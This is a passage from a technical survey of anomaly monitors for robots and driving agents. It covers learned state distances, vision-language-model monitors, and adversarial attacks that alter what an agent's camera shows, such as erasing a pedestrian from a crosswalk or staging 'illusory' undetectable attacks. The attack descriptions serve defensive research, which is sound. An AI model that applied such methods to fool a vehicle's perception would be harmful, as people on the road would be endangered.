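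TEB did better than the other agents on six tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, with best success rates of 87.9 percent for pulling a stick and 98.4 percent for pushing an object back. Using predicted instead of recorded rewards helped on most of the three tasks where the two were compared.

### How much the metric contributes

Most of these methods change several things at once. DBC, for example, also trains its encoder to predict rewards and next embeddings, and SimSR scales its embeddings to equal length. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the distance caused the improvement. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these effects by comparing five metric-based methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and distraction.

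They also measured the embeddings directly, with a score called the denoising factor. Pos is the average distance between embeddings of the same state with different distractions, and Neg is the average distance between embeddings of two random observations:

denoising factor = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If Pos is 1 and Neg is 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder scores 1 if it ignores the distractions completely, and 0 if it places two observations of the same state with different distractions as far apart as two random observations.

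SimSR had the best results when the observations were numbers such as joint angles with random noise added, and RAP did best on images. But SAC and DeepMDP, which have no distance loss, were highly competitive, and DBC consistently did worst. Greyscale videos, the usual test of whether a method can ignore distractions, were hardly more difficult than a plain background, and even SAC lost little reward on greyscale videos not used in training. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a distance measures semantic similarity. Unseen colour videos were harder, and all the methods did poorly on still images not used in training.

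Much of SimSR's advantage came from self-prediction, or training the encoder so that the current embedding and action predict the next embedding. Layer normalisation, which gives each embedding's features a standard average and spread, also mattered. On a difficult finger-turning task, it raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926. SimSR scored 917 with the same addition, while DBC stayed at about 96.

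Luo and colleagues isolated the metric by training a separate encoder, using only the distance loss, on data collected by a SAC agent that had its own encoder. The agent never used the separate encoder, so a better policy could not improve that encoder's score. The distance loss alone removed some of the noise, but self-prediction alone removed more, and adding the distance loss to self-prediction generally did not help further.

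This is the most direct evidence on what the metric contributes, but it comes from six tasks with numerical observations. Independent random noise can't be predicted, so self-prediction does little to preserve it in the representation. The reward term might matter more with video, which is partly predictable.

Luo and colleagues also explain why a learned metric can fall short of the theory. The policy-dependent distance ignores distractions only if the policy does. The distance should also describe the current policy, but the stored rewards often come from earlier versions of that policy.

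An encoder could discard all information about pedestrians and still have a denoising factor close to 1, because two random driving frames usually differ in speed, road and traffic, and very rarely only in a pedestrian. For a detector, a stricter test would use the same scene with the pedestrian erased as the second observation.

### Learned distances as detectors

A detector based on a learned distance would embed each new frame and raise an alarm if no recorded embedding is close. But the encoder learns only from pairs of frames that the agent has collected, so when the agent meets a new kind of situation, such as the first pedestrian it sees, the distance is an extrapolation.

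The encoder may extrapolate badly. Training teaches it to discard details that had no effect on rewards, such as clouds and shop signs, and it may discard a small upright shape beside the road too. The first frame containing a pedestrian would then be embedded near frames of the empty road. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information in this way could lead to "unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios". Conversely, a harmless new texture could produce an unusual embedding and a false alarm. Capping or fixing the length of embeddings stabilises training, but it also prevents a new frame from standing out by having an unusually long embedding.

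An encoder can also fail on familiar objects if they always appeared together in training. If pedestrians crossed only when the traffic light was red for cars, the encoder can separate "brake" from "drive on" by the light's colour alone, much as the CoinRun agent could rely on the wall instead of the coin. It would then give a pedestrian crossing on green almost the same embedding as an empty road. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that grouping observations by the exact bisimulation metric keeps only the factors that causally affect present and future rewards. But an encoder learns from samples, and if the light and the pedestrian always coincide in them, an encoder that uses only the light fits the samples just as well.

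Training in several environments can help separate such causes. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) looks for features whose relation to the reward stays the same when other things change. Suppose that driving through a red light hits somebody 90 percent of the time in one city and 30 percent in another, while driving into an occupied crosswalk hits somebody in both. Only the second relation is stable, so the method should keep the pedestrian as a feature.

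The paper has two versions of this idea. The first assumes linear relations and a given list of variables. It finds the variables that cause the reward, then the causes of those variables, and so on, at a confidence level the engineer chooses. The second uses gradient descent to learn features from observations, constrained to remain valid across environments. Neither version can separate the light from the pedestrian if they coincide in every city, or learn about pedestrians from cities that have none.

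The experiments on learned distances described here measured rewards, success rates and denoising, not how well such a distance would work in a detector. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues mention detecting shifts between training and test observations as future work, but they suggest doing so with an ensemble of dynamics models rather than the distance itself.

TEB comes closer, because it uses its distance to measure novelty. The agent earns a bonus for moving away from an average of recent experience, as measured by predicted reward and next state. In one maze without rewards, the agent visited 87 percent of the map within 100,000 steps, compared with 71 percent for the best rival. But the agent received its position directly in the mazes, so this did not test distances learned from images. Errors also matter less in exploration than in detection. If the bonus is too low in one corner of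 a maze, the agent may just reach it later, but if a car's detector underestimates how new the first pedestrian is, it gives no warning.

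## Pretrained vision and language models as judges of meaning

A distance between states learned from an agent's own experience can only extrapolate when the agent first encounters a pedestrian. Pretrained vision and language models are trained on huge collections of human-made images and text, which include many examples of pedestrians and the words for them. An engineer can therefore use such a model to judge how similar two states are in meaning, instead of deriving similarity from the agent's rewards.

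One way to judge whether two states are similar in meaning is to measure the distance between their embeddings. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training moves the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The caption "A pedestrian on a crosswalk" fits the same scene at noon and at dusk, so the embeddings of the two frames should end up close together. Detectors usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

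Another way is to turn each frame into a written description, such as a list of objects, and have a language model compare or judge the descriptions. This removes lighting and texture unless the description mentions them. The most direct way is to show the frame to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, and ask whether the scene is unusual for the task.

### Traffic lights on a truck

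Tesla's driver-assistance system has switched itself off because of a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, and its cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The car recognised real objects or realistic pictures of them, but their surroundings changed what it should have done. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning confusing combinations of individually familiar things. This is a third use of the term, besides new classes and changed dynamics.

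They recreated these cases in the CARLA driving simulator and added drives past strange objects such as an elephant or a boat. Twice a second, an object detector listed what was in view, with phrases such as "on a billboard". OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered four questions about each object, including whether it was common on the road and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre, and then classified the whole scene.

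For comparison, they tested the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, detector's descriptions | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, correct descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The scoring favours monitors that raise many alarms. A monitor catches an anomaly if it raises at least one alarm while the anomaly is in view, but false alarms count at every time step. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 22 percent of time steps would catch about 92 percent of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The result in the first row is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The result in the second row is better evidence, because random alarms in 8 percent of time steps would catch only about 57 percent of these anomalies.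 That result suggests that the language model judged the scenes well and that most errors came from the descriptions.

The language model had no way to detect those errors. It caught 9 percent of the mistakes made by the car's own object detector, while SCOD caught 80 percent at a similar false alarm rate. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend using the two kinds of monitor together.

### A fast check and a slow one

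A language model that writes out its reasoning may also answer too late. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to give a reasoned answer. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 500 metres in that time.

Their system, AESOP, splits the work into a fast check and a slow one. Before deployment, it stores embeddings e₁, e₂, … of observations from normal operation. In the simplest version of the fast check, the anomaly score of a new observation with embedding e is

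score = − (largest cosine similarity between e and any stored embedding)

The threshold is the score that 95 percent of normal observations fall below. Each observation must be scored only against the others, since it would otherwise match itself perfectly. Listing the objects in view and embedding the list took about 0.05 seconds on a small onboard computer.

An alarm starts the slow check. A language model classifies the anomaly as dangerous or harmless and, if it is dangerous, selects a fallback. On written descriptions of air taxi scenes, GPT-4 selected a fallback for 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

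The vehicle has to stay safe while it waits, so AESOP plans a route to its goal and several recovery routes at the same time, for example to different landing sites. The recovery routes are identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the slow check may take. After an alarm, the vehicle follows this shared part, so it can still reach every fallback when the answer arrives. In 500 simulated drone flights with a limit of 1.5 seconds, AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23 percent of flights, and one that started planning only after the danger was detected did so in 15 percent. The guarantee holds only if the check finishes within the limit, and GPT-4's 18.9 seconds is far longer.

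Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone, using the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo for the slow check. A keyboard on the ground, which was not in the recorded data, set off the fast check, and the language model correctly let the drone land. When another drone occupied the landing pad, the model chose a different pad.

They compared several fast checks with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on the CARLA anomalies.

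| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, reasoning about the image | 89% | 10% |
| Text embeddings of correct object lists (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, familiar routes | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, unfamiliar routes | 99% | 57% |

CLIP did well only when the stored embeddings included ordinary frames from the same routes as the anomalies. Otherwise, it flagged more than half of the normal frames. Sinha and colleagues explain that CLIP's embeddings mix visual and semantic features, so a street that looks slightly different counts as new. Text embeddings avoided this problem, but the result in the table assumes a perfect object detector.

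*Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) reverses the fast check by looking for known hazards instead of novelty. It stores embeddings of things that have caused trouble before and searches the camera image for similar things. After each new disturbance, a VLM identifies the cause. This should raise fewer alarms about harmless novelties, but the system can't recognize pedestrians as a hazard until one has caused trouble.

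### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Newer VLMs can judge images without an object detector. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) asked more than 30 VLMs whether real driving photographs were anomalous. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on several thousand labelled photographs. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested how well a VLM of similar size could monitor driving videos at a usable speed.

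Whether an action is correct depends on the scene. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign without braking. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore judge the action together with the scene. A VLM receives part of a video clip, cut off 2.5 seconds before the clip ends, and names the action the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. A second step compares this answer with what the car did next.

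| Monitor | Test material | Accuracy | Anomalies caught | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly (Brusnicki and colleagues) | Real photographs | 85% | 70% | 24.9 s |
| GPT-5, asked directly (Brusnicki and colleagues) | Real photographs | 83% | 77% | 28.7 s |
| Small model after training (Brusnicki and colleagues) | Real photographs | 94% | 91% | 0.08 s |
| Small model without training (Runwal and colleagues) | Hazard-test videos | 60% | 77% | 0.49 s |
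| Two-step monitor (Adejumo and colleagues) | Generated videos | 83% | 77% | about 47 s |

The trained small model is both the most accurate and the fastest, but half of its test images were anomalous. Its figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3 percent, or roughly 100 false alarms an hour at one frame a second on an ordinary road. Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed the labels for both training and testing, and two people corrected them, so the model may have partly learned what these annotators call anomalous.

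Training can also help much less with new kinds of scenes. When Adejumo and colleagues trained their own model, its accuracy was 93.6 percent on test videos that were variants of the training scenarios, but about 73 percent on new scenarios. The same monitor was more accurate on new scenarios without training.

Runwal and colleagues' monitor responds within half a second, but 62 percent of its alarms on video were false. They had set safety targets of at most 20 percent false alarms and 10 percent missed hazards. On still photographs of roads, 83 percent of its alarms were correct, but choosing images at random would have done almost as well because 79 percent of the photographs showed damage.

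The two-step monitor is worse at catching failures to react than needless reactions, a difference that matters at a crosswalk but doesn't show in its average. In a variant where people marked where to cut off each video, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard in an unusual form. It also compares the required action with one the car has already taken, so even a faster version could not warn the driver before the car acts.

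### Monitoring vision-language-action policies

Many robots now run on vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These policies usually start from a pretrained VLM, so their features contain some of the semantic information the VLM learned in pretraining.

The delay has led to a similar split between fast and slow checks. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive actions are consistent and uses a VLM to assess the robot's progress on the task. The consistency check can catch erratic movements, while the VLM is meant to catch a robot that moves smoothly but does the wrong thing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the robot doesn't have to stop and wait for the VLM's answers, so the system can query it often.

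*RC-NF* (2026) used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 as anomaly scorers for a robot arm, but only once a second because of their latency. Its own detector is a normalizing flow that learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the relevant objects normally move. This detector responds in less than 100 milliseconds, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no additional model because it combines the Mahalanobis distance on the policy's last-layer features with a check for inconsistent actions.

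*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that, in three robotic case studies, general-purpose VLMs could warn of unsafe events before they happened. The tests used recorded data, so they don't show whether a robot could have acted on the warnings in time.

### Semantic novelty in exploration

Semantic information from pretrained models can also help during training. When rewards are rare, researchers often give the agent a bonus for reaching new states. If the bonus depends on pixels or on the error in predicting the next frame, a television showing random static keeps producing bonuses, because every frame is new and unpredictable. The agent may then stay in front of the screen, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls the noisy-TV problem.

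*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives agents a bonus for novelty, measured with embeddings from models trained on captioned images. Static looks different in each frame but fits the same caption, so the bonus should soon fade. Picking up a cup from a table calls for a different caption, so it should earn a bonus. In simulated 3D environments, this method made agents explore in ways relevant to the task and perform better, both at handling everyday objects and at searching a large world.

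The meaning of the words may not be what helps. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) replaced messages such as "go to the red door" with arbitrary numbers. The agents could no longer tell that the red door and the blue door are both doors, but they did nearly as well. In these tasks, language helped mainly by grouping many states under one message, and someone had already decided which differences deserved a separate message.

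*SENSEI* (2025) uses a VLM to pick the more interesting of two images. It turns many such comparisons into a reward function and trains a world model to predict that reward. The agent first goes to interesting states and from there looks for situations in which its world model's predictions are uncertain. In both test environments, it collected more of the task's reward than Plan2Explore, an earlier method that seeks out only uncertainty.

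Semantic novelty handles a television showing static better than one showing real programmes. A cat, a ship and a football match have different captions, so the embedding changes with the channel. The billboard that plays videos would cause the same problem, although a bisimulation metric ignores the billboard. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* rewards the agent for improving its predictions, without using a pretrained model to judge meaning. The agent cannot learn to predict random static, so it gets no reward for watching it.

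### Pairs that CLIP cannot separate

CLIP can give nearly identical embeddings to images that people easily tell apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such "CLIP-blind pairs". The two images in a pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. The researchers wrote simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly.

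CLIP hardly encodes which way a dog is facing, perhaps because captions rarely mention it. Chatbots that use CLIP as their image encoder had the same weakness. In a 2023 test, chatbots answered a question about each image in a pair, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25 percent. All the chatbots except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points behind people.

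In a second test, CLIP-type models had to match two images to two descriptions. The original CLIP got 19.3 percent of the pairs right, and the best of the ten models got 39.3 percent. No model exceeded 26.7 percent on the presence of specific features, the category closest to the missing pedestrian. Each category has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a category's score by almost 7 points. The search also selected pairs on which CLIP fails, so the scores don't measure how common such pairs are on a road.

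Training can reduce the problem. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) raised a CLIP model's score on this second test from 18.5 to 30.4 percent with edited images and longer captions. Chatbots have improved more. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, report between 51.5 and 69.4 percent on the chatbot test for several trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. (These figures are comparable with the older ones only if they also count pairs, because guessing single answers would give about 50 percent.)

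Fine detail is still difficult for the newest models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, the best score was 27.5 percent on a counting task and 69.2 percent on colour perception.

The crosswalk frame shows why small objects are hard for CLIP. The original model resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels and, in the version used for the search, divides it into 256 square patches. Our distant pedestrian would be about 5 pixels wide and 11 high after enlargement, so they could fit inside a single patch. The embedding of the whole image could easily be almost the same with or without them.

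This is a particular risk for fast-and-slow systems. If the fast check uses CLIP and doesn't flag the occupied crosswalk as unusual, the slow model never receives the image, even if it would have judged it correctly.

### Human expectations and the robot's abilities

Language models' judgments of what is unusual or confusing come from people, but a robot may fail for other reasons. Elhafsi and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials, they added an object that people would expect to confuse the robot, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. In another 250, the extra object looked nothing like the blocks or bowls.

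The language model's flags matched human intuition fairly well. It flagged 86 percent of the confusing objects and 16 percent of the others, compared with 51 and 24 percent for an autoencoder. But with a confusing object on the table, the robot failed in 52 percent of flagged trials and 68 percent of unflagged ones. The flags were therefore useless for predicting failure, even though most of them made sense to a person. The robot often reached for empty parts of the table, and it failed about 30 percent of the time even with no extra object.

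A detector based on the robot's own features or costs has this problem to a lesser degree. Elhafsi and colleagues suggest training the language model on data from that robot or giving it access to the robot's states and actions.

### How the question is worded

Ahmed and Courville argued that an anomaly is defined only relative to a context. With a language model, the engineer can write the context into the prompt. For example, the engineer can specify in one prompt that the car only has to avoid collisions, and in another that it must obey a law about pedestrians. The same model could then treat the deer differently under each prompt.

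However, changes in wording that should not matter can also change the answer. Elhafsi and colleagues corrected two of their model's mistakes just by listing the objects in a different order. When Brusnicki and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, "Is this traffic scene anomalous? Yes or No", it caught 62 percent of the anomalies. It caught 94 percent when the prompt told it to consider the street, the infrastructure, the moving objects and the environment in turn, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 79 to 71 percent. Runwal and colleagues' model gave no usable answers with their shortest prompt.

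Adejumo and colleagues raised the accuracy of a simpler, one-step monitor from 62.1 to 74.5 percent by adding an instruction to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them. They chose the instruction from more than 30 versions by testing them on the same videos, so the improvement on new videos is likely to be smaller.

### States without a natural picture or description

Some differences between states, such as how fast the pole on the cart is falling or how well a car's brakes work, don't show up in a single picture or in an ordinary description of that picture.

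An engineer can give the model such measurements as text, but language models are often poor at interpreting lists of numbers. In Adejumo and colleagues' tests on 80 videos, the monitor was right 54 times when it received the car's speeds and headings as numbers, and 67 times when a program first turned them into a sentence, such as one saying that the car had slowed to a stop. Someone has to write the rules for that program, including the speed below which a car counts as stopped.

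Even when everything relevant is visible, a VLM's judgments can depend on whether objects look the way people would expect. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a VLM to choose which of an agent's past experiences it should learn from, such as picking up a key or opening a door. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the pictures, replacing familiar objects with misleading or abstract ones. The agent learned much more slowly, even though the states, actions and rewards, and therefore every bisimulation distance, stayed the same.

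## Manipulated observations that change meaning

An attacker can alter an agent's observations so that the agent acts as if it were in a different state. For example, the attacker can make a crosswalk look empty while a pedestrian is still in it. Definitions based on dynamics treat this as only a sensory anomaly, but the frame now has a different meaning for the agent.

### The usual security model

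*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) sets out the model that many later defences use. At each step, the attacker knows the true state s and shows the agent a false one, ŝ. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but that action is applied in s. The attacker must choose ŝ from a set B(s) of "neighboring" states, which are supposed to keep the observation "still meaningful". For images, researchers usually limit the L-infinity distance, so the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. Tests have used limits such as 1/255 and 15/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

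Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the damage:

largest loss of value ≤ α · largest difference between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ)

The difference between the policy's action probabilities runs from 0 to 1, as in the policy similarity metric. The constant α is 2 · (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) times the largest possible reward or penalty. In the crosswalk example, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 10, α is 1,820. Values in this example lie between −10 and 1, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities differ by less than about 0.006. The bound's main use is to motivate a training penalty for policies that act differently on s and on the frames in B(s).

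This penalty makes sense only if the right action in s is also right for every frame in B(s), so it assumes that a small pixel change preserves meaning. At the crosswalk, that assumption can fail even with the larger limit of 0.059. In fog, a pedestrian may differ from the road by only 0.05. The attacker can then erase the pedestrian within the limit, and the penalty trains the car to act the same way whether or not the pedestrian is there. Conversely, darkening the whole scene by 0.1 exceeds the limit, although it shouldn't change what the car does.

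On a clear day, the limit also excludes the most dangerous change, which is erasing the pedestrian. This changes eight pixels by 0.6, about ten times the limit, so a defence can pass without being tested on a missing pedestrian.

### Harmless changes outside the limit

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) criticises the pixel limit by testing Atari agents with simple changes to the picture, including blur, altered brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, and slight shifts and rotations. None of these changes requires knowledge of the agent. Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the lowest possible score).

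In Pong, shifting the picture by one or two pixels in each direction caused damage of 1.0. In James Bond, changing the brightness and contrast caused damage of 0.91, while an attack optimised against the agent caused 0.45. The optimised attack changed the picture's appearance more, with an LPIPS distance more than 20 times as large.

Training against norm-limited attacks did not solve the problem. At the strengths Korkmaz first used, agents trained this way mostly did about as badly as ordinary ones. One exception was blur in the game BankHeist, which ruined an ordinary agent's performance but hardly affected an agent trained with the penalty of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. At other strengths, the specially trained agents often did worse than ordinary ones. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255, made the performance of one specially trained agent collapse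 but barely affected an ordinary agent. Korkmaz suggests that norm-limited attacks mostly add fine-grained noise, so training against them can leave an agent more vulnerable to smooth changes across the whole picture.

These experiments show that an agent can resist every change within the limit and still fail on harmless ones outside it. They don't test changes in meaning, because the Pong ball stays in the same place relative to the paddles.

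### When the false frame shows a different situation

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that recent defences looked strong because norm-limited changes barely alter what a scene means. Two of the strongest, DMBP and DP-DQN, use a diffusion model to estimate the true frame from a corrupted one, which works as long as the corrupted frame still contains the relevant information. DMBP also copes with most of Korkmaz's changes. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an agent with DMBP still scored 20 on blurred frames and 14.6 on frames rotated by one degree.

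Sun and colleagues instead tested realistic false frames that show a different situation. SHIFT-O changes part of the current scene, for example by removing the pedestrian from a crosswalk. SHIFT-I shows a plausible course of events that isn't happening, such as the agent having already passed the crosswalk. The table gives results for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, with an agent protected by DP-DQN. An ordinary agent scores 34.1 on Freeway without any attack.

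| Manipulation | Score | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | SSIM with true frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 1/255 | 30.0 to 30.8 | 4 to 7% | 3.5 | 0.996 to 0.997 |
| Pixel changes up to 15/255 | 28.5 to 29.4 | 3 to 10% | 4.4 to 6.1 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 27% | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22% | 9.3 | 0.60 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 23% | 1.0 | 0.999 |
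| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51% | 1.1 | 0.990 |

Attacks that changed the meaning of observations did the most damage, which supports the argument. The losses were larger in other environments. With the DMBP defence, the Pong score fell from 21 to −14.0 under SHIFT-O and −20.6 under SHIFT-I, and the score in a driving simulator fell from 40.3 to 20.8 and 6.2, respectively. But these tests assume an attacker who knows the policy, the defence and the true state, and can replace frames in real time.

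The low reconstruction errors are weaker evidence of stealth than they look, because Sun and colleagues designed their method to keep that error low. They also tried two detectors that measure how much successive frames differ. Both flagged all the attacks at 15/255 and missed SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I, but they also missed the one-degree rotation. Neither detector used the agent's actions, so a dynamics-based detector might do better, especially when a pedestrian suddenly vanishes.

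### The nearest valid frame

Sun and colleagues also define when a manipulation changes a frame's meaning. They treat each frame as a state and call it valid if the agent could reach it under some policy. By their definition, a manipulation changes the meaning if the valid frame nearest to the manipulated one in L2 distance is not the true frame.

The definition gives sensible results in clear cases. Adding faint noise to a frame of the occupied crosswalk normally leaves the true frame as the nearest valid one, so the meaning is unchanged. If the manipulation removes the pedestrian, the nearest valid frame is the empty crosswalk, so the meaning has changed. This is true even in fog, where the removal is a small enough change to be allowed under the usual security model.

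However, the definition still uses pixel distance to find the nearest frame. Suppose that the light never varies, all pedestrians are equally dark, and an attacker gradually fades a pedestrian from the normal contrast of 0.6. At a contrast of 0.31, the nearest frame shows an occupied crosswalk, and at 0.29 it shows an empty one. Under this definition, the meaning therefore changes at half the normal contrast, although a driver could probably see the pedestrian in both frames.

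It also treats every other valid frame as having a different meaning. If clouds sometimes pass over the road, the slightly darker scene is a valid frame, so a manipulation that imitates a cloud changes the meaning. Moving the pedestrian by one pixel also changes it. One could instead require the true state and the displayed state to be far apart in bisimulation distance, which ignores lighting, but an engineer can rarely compute that distance for a real road.

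Nobody has a list of all valid frames, so Sun and colleagues rely on indirect measures such as reconstruction error and the share of changed actions. The share of changed actions is a poor sign of changed meaning, because the one-degree rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O did.

### Three properties of a manipulation

Sun and colleagues compare manipulations by three properties: changed meaning (as just defined), consistency with history, and faithfulness to the true trajectory. Consistency with history requires that the nearest valid frame could have followed the agent's earlier observations. Faithfulness to the true trajectory requires the last few observations to stay close to the true frames. Sun and colleagues argue that existing methods achieve only two of the three properties.

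| Manipulation | Changed meaning | Consistent with history | Faithful to the true trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

They call this a "fundamental trilemma", but they are summarizing existing methods, not proving a limit, and they leave open whether a better method exists. The crosswalk example suggests that some situations allow all three properties. If the pedestrian is missing from every frame since the crosswalk came into view, nothing vanishes abruptly, and each frame is at an L2 distance of only 1.70 from the true one. A defender therefore can't assume that one of the three properties will fail.

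The scores also don't fully match the table. SHIFT-I is supposed to be unfaithful to the truth, but its SSIM of 0.990 is far higher than the 0.60 for a harmless one-pixel shift. A false situation in Freeway can look almost exactly like the true one.

### Defences that use only the observations

A defence can also allow for several possible true states instead of estimating one. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an agent that tracks the set of all states compatible with its observations and past actions, then chooses the action with the best worst-case value over that set. On two grid worlds and the cart-pole task, using this rule while acting gave much more protection than using it in the training updates.

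The set contains only states within ε of the current observation, and Venkatesh and colleagues explicitly exclude larger changes of meaning from their security model. On a clear day, frames of an empty crosswalk and an occupied one differ by 0.6, so with ε = 0.059, the set for the empty crosswalk doesn't include the occupied one. Raising ε to 0.6 would include it, but the car would then have to brake at every empty crosswalk. Even with the small values of ε that Venkatesh and colleagues tested, the agent was sometimes too cautious when there was no attacker.

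VLMs could in principle notice that something is missing from a frame. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine of them on photographs of objects with an essential part removed. They noticed the missing part in only 40 to 70 percent of cases, although they answered correctly for 94 to 100 percent of the original photographs. A missing pedestrian should be even harder to notice, because an empty crosswalk is ordinary.

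### Why a perfect imitation is undetectable

Better models can't solve this problem completely. If false observations follow exactly the same distribution as normal ones, no detector that receives only observations can beat chance. The argument has four steps:

1. Let P be the distribution of the sequences of observations and actions in normal operation, and Q their distribution under attack.
2. A detector divides all possible sequences into those that raise an alarm and those that don't.
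3. Its false alarm rate is the probability of the alarm group under P, and its detection rate is the probability of the same group under Q.
4. If P and Q are identical, these two rates are equal, however the detector divides the sequences.

A detector that catches 95 percent of such attacks therefore also flags 95 percent of normal sequences, and its AUROC is 0.5. This holds whether the detector uses pixels, features, a model of the dynamics or a VLM.

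*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attack can meet this condition and still do harm. Its simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. To apply this to the crosswalk, suppose that a third of crosswalks are occupied. The attacker makes every occupied crosswalk look empty and half of the empty ones look occupied. The car still sees a third of crosswalks as occupied, so nothing looks unusual, but it drives on whenever there is a real pedestrian. In a longer episode, the later observations would also have to follow normally from the car's actions.

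An attacker who avoids detection can do less damage. In the original example, such an attacker reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 1/6, whereas one who didn't care about detection could reduce it to 0.

An imperfect imitation can also be hard to detect. A standard inequality limits the detection rate to the false alarm rate plus √(KL / 2), where KL measures how much P and Q differ. If KL is 0.02, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 percent can catch at most 11 percent of the attacks.

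Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks. With a false alarm rate of 3 percent, PEDM, the detector based on predicted next states, caught nearly all of the older attacks but very few of the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks easily recognised the older attacks but flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes, though this sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. The observations in these tasks were short lists of measurements, and Sun and colleagues report that the method does not scale to images.

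### Checking against a second sensor

The argument applies only to information that the attacker controls. Suppose the car also has a radar that the attacker can't manipulate. The camera frames may follow their normal distribution, but the pairs of camera and radar readings don't. In the crosswalk version of the example, the attacker falsifies two thirds of the frames, and a perfect radar would contradict every false frame. If the radar is wrong 5 percent of the time, an alarm that goes off at every disagreement catches 95 percent of the false frames and flags 5 percent of the true ones.

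A trusted record of the state helps in the same way. Sun and colleagues note that an agent could detect SHIFT-I if it had access to even one true state before the attack succeeded. Franzmeyer and colleagues call for better protection of the channels that carry observations.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) presents such a check for robot arms. The detector uses the joint sensors and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then finds where the policy's visual features resemble the arm, using Mahalanobis distances to typical arm and background features. It raises an alarm if the two locations are far apart.

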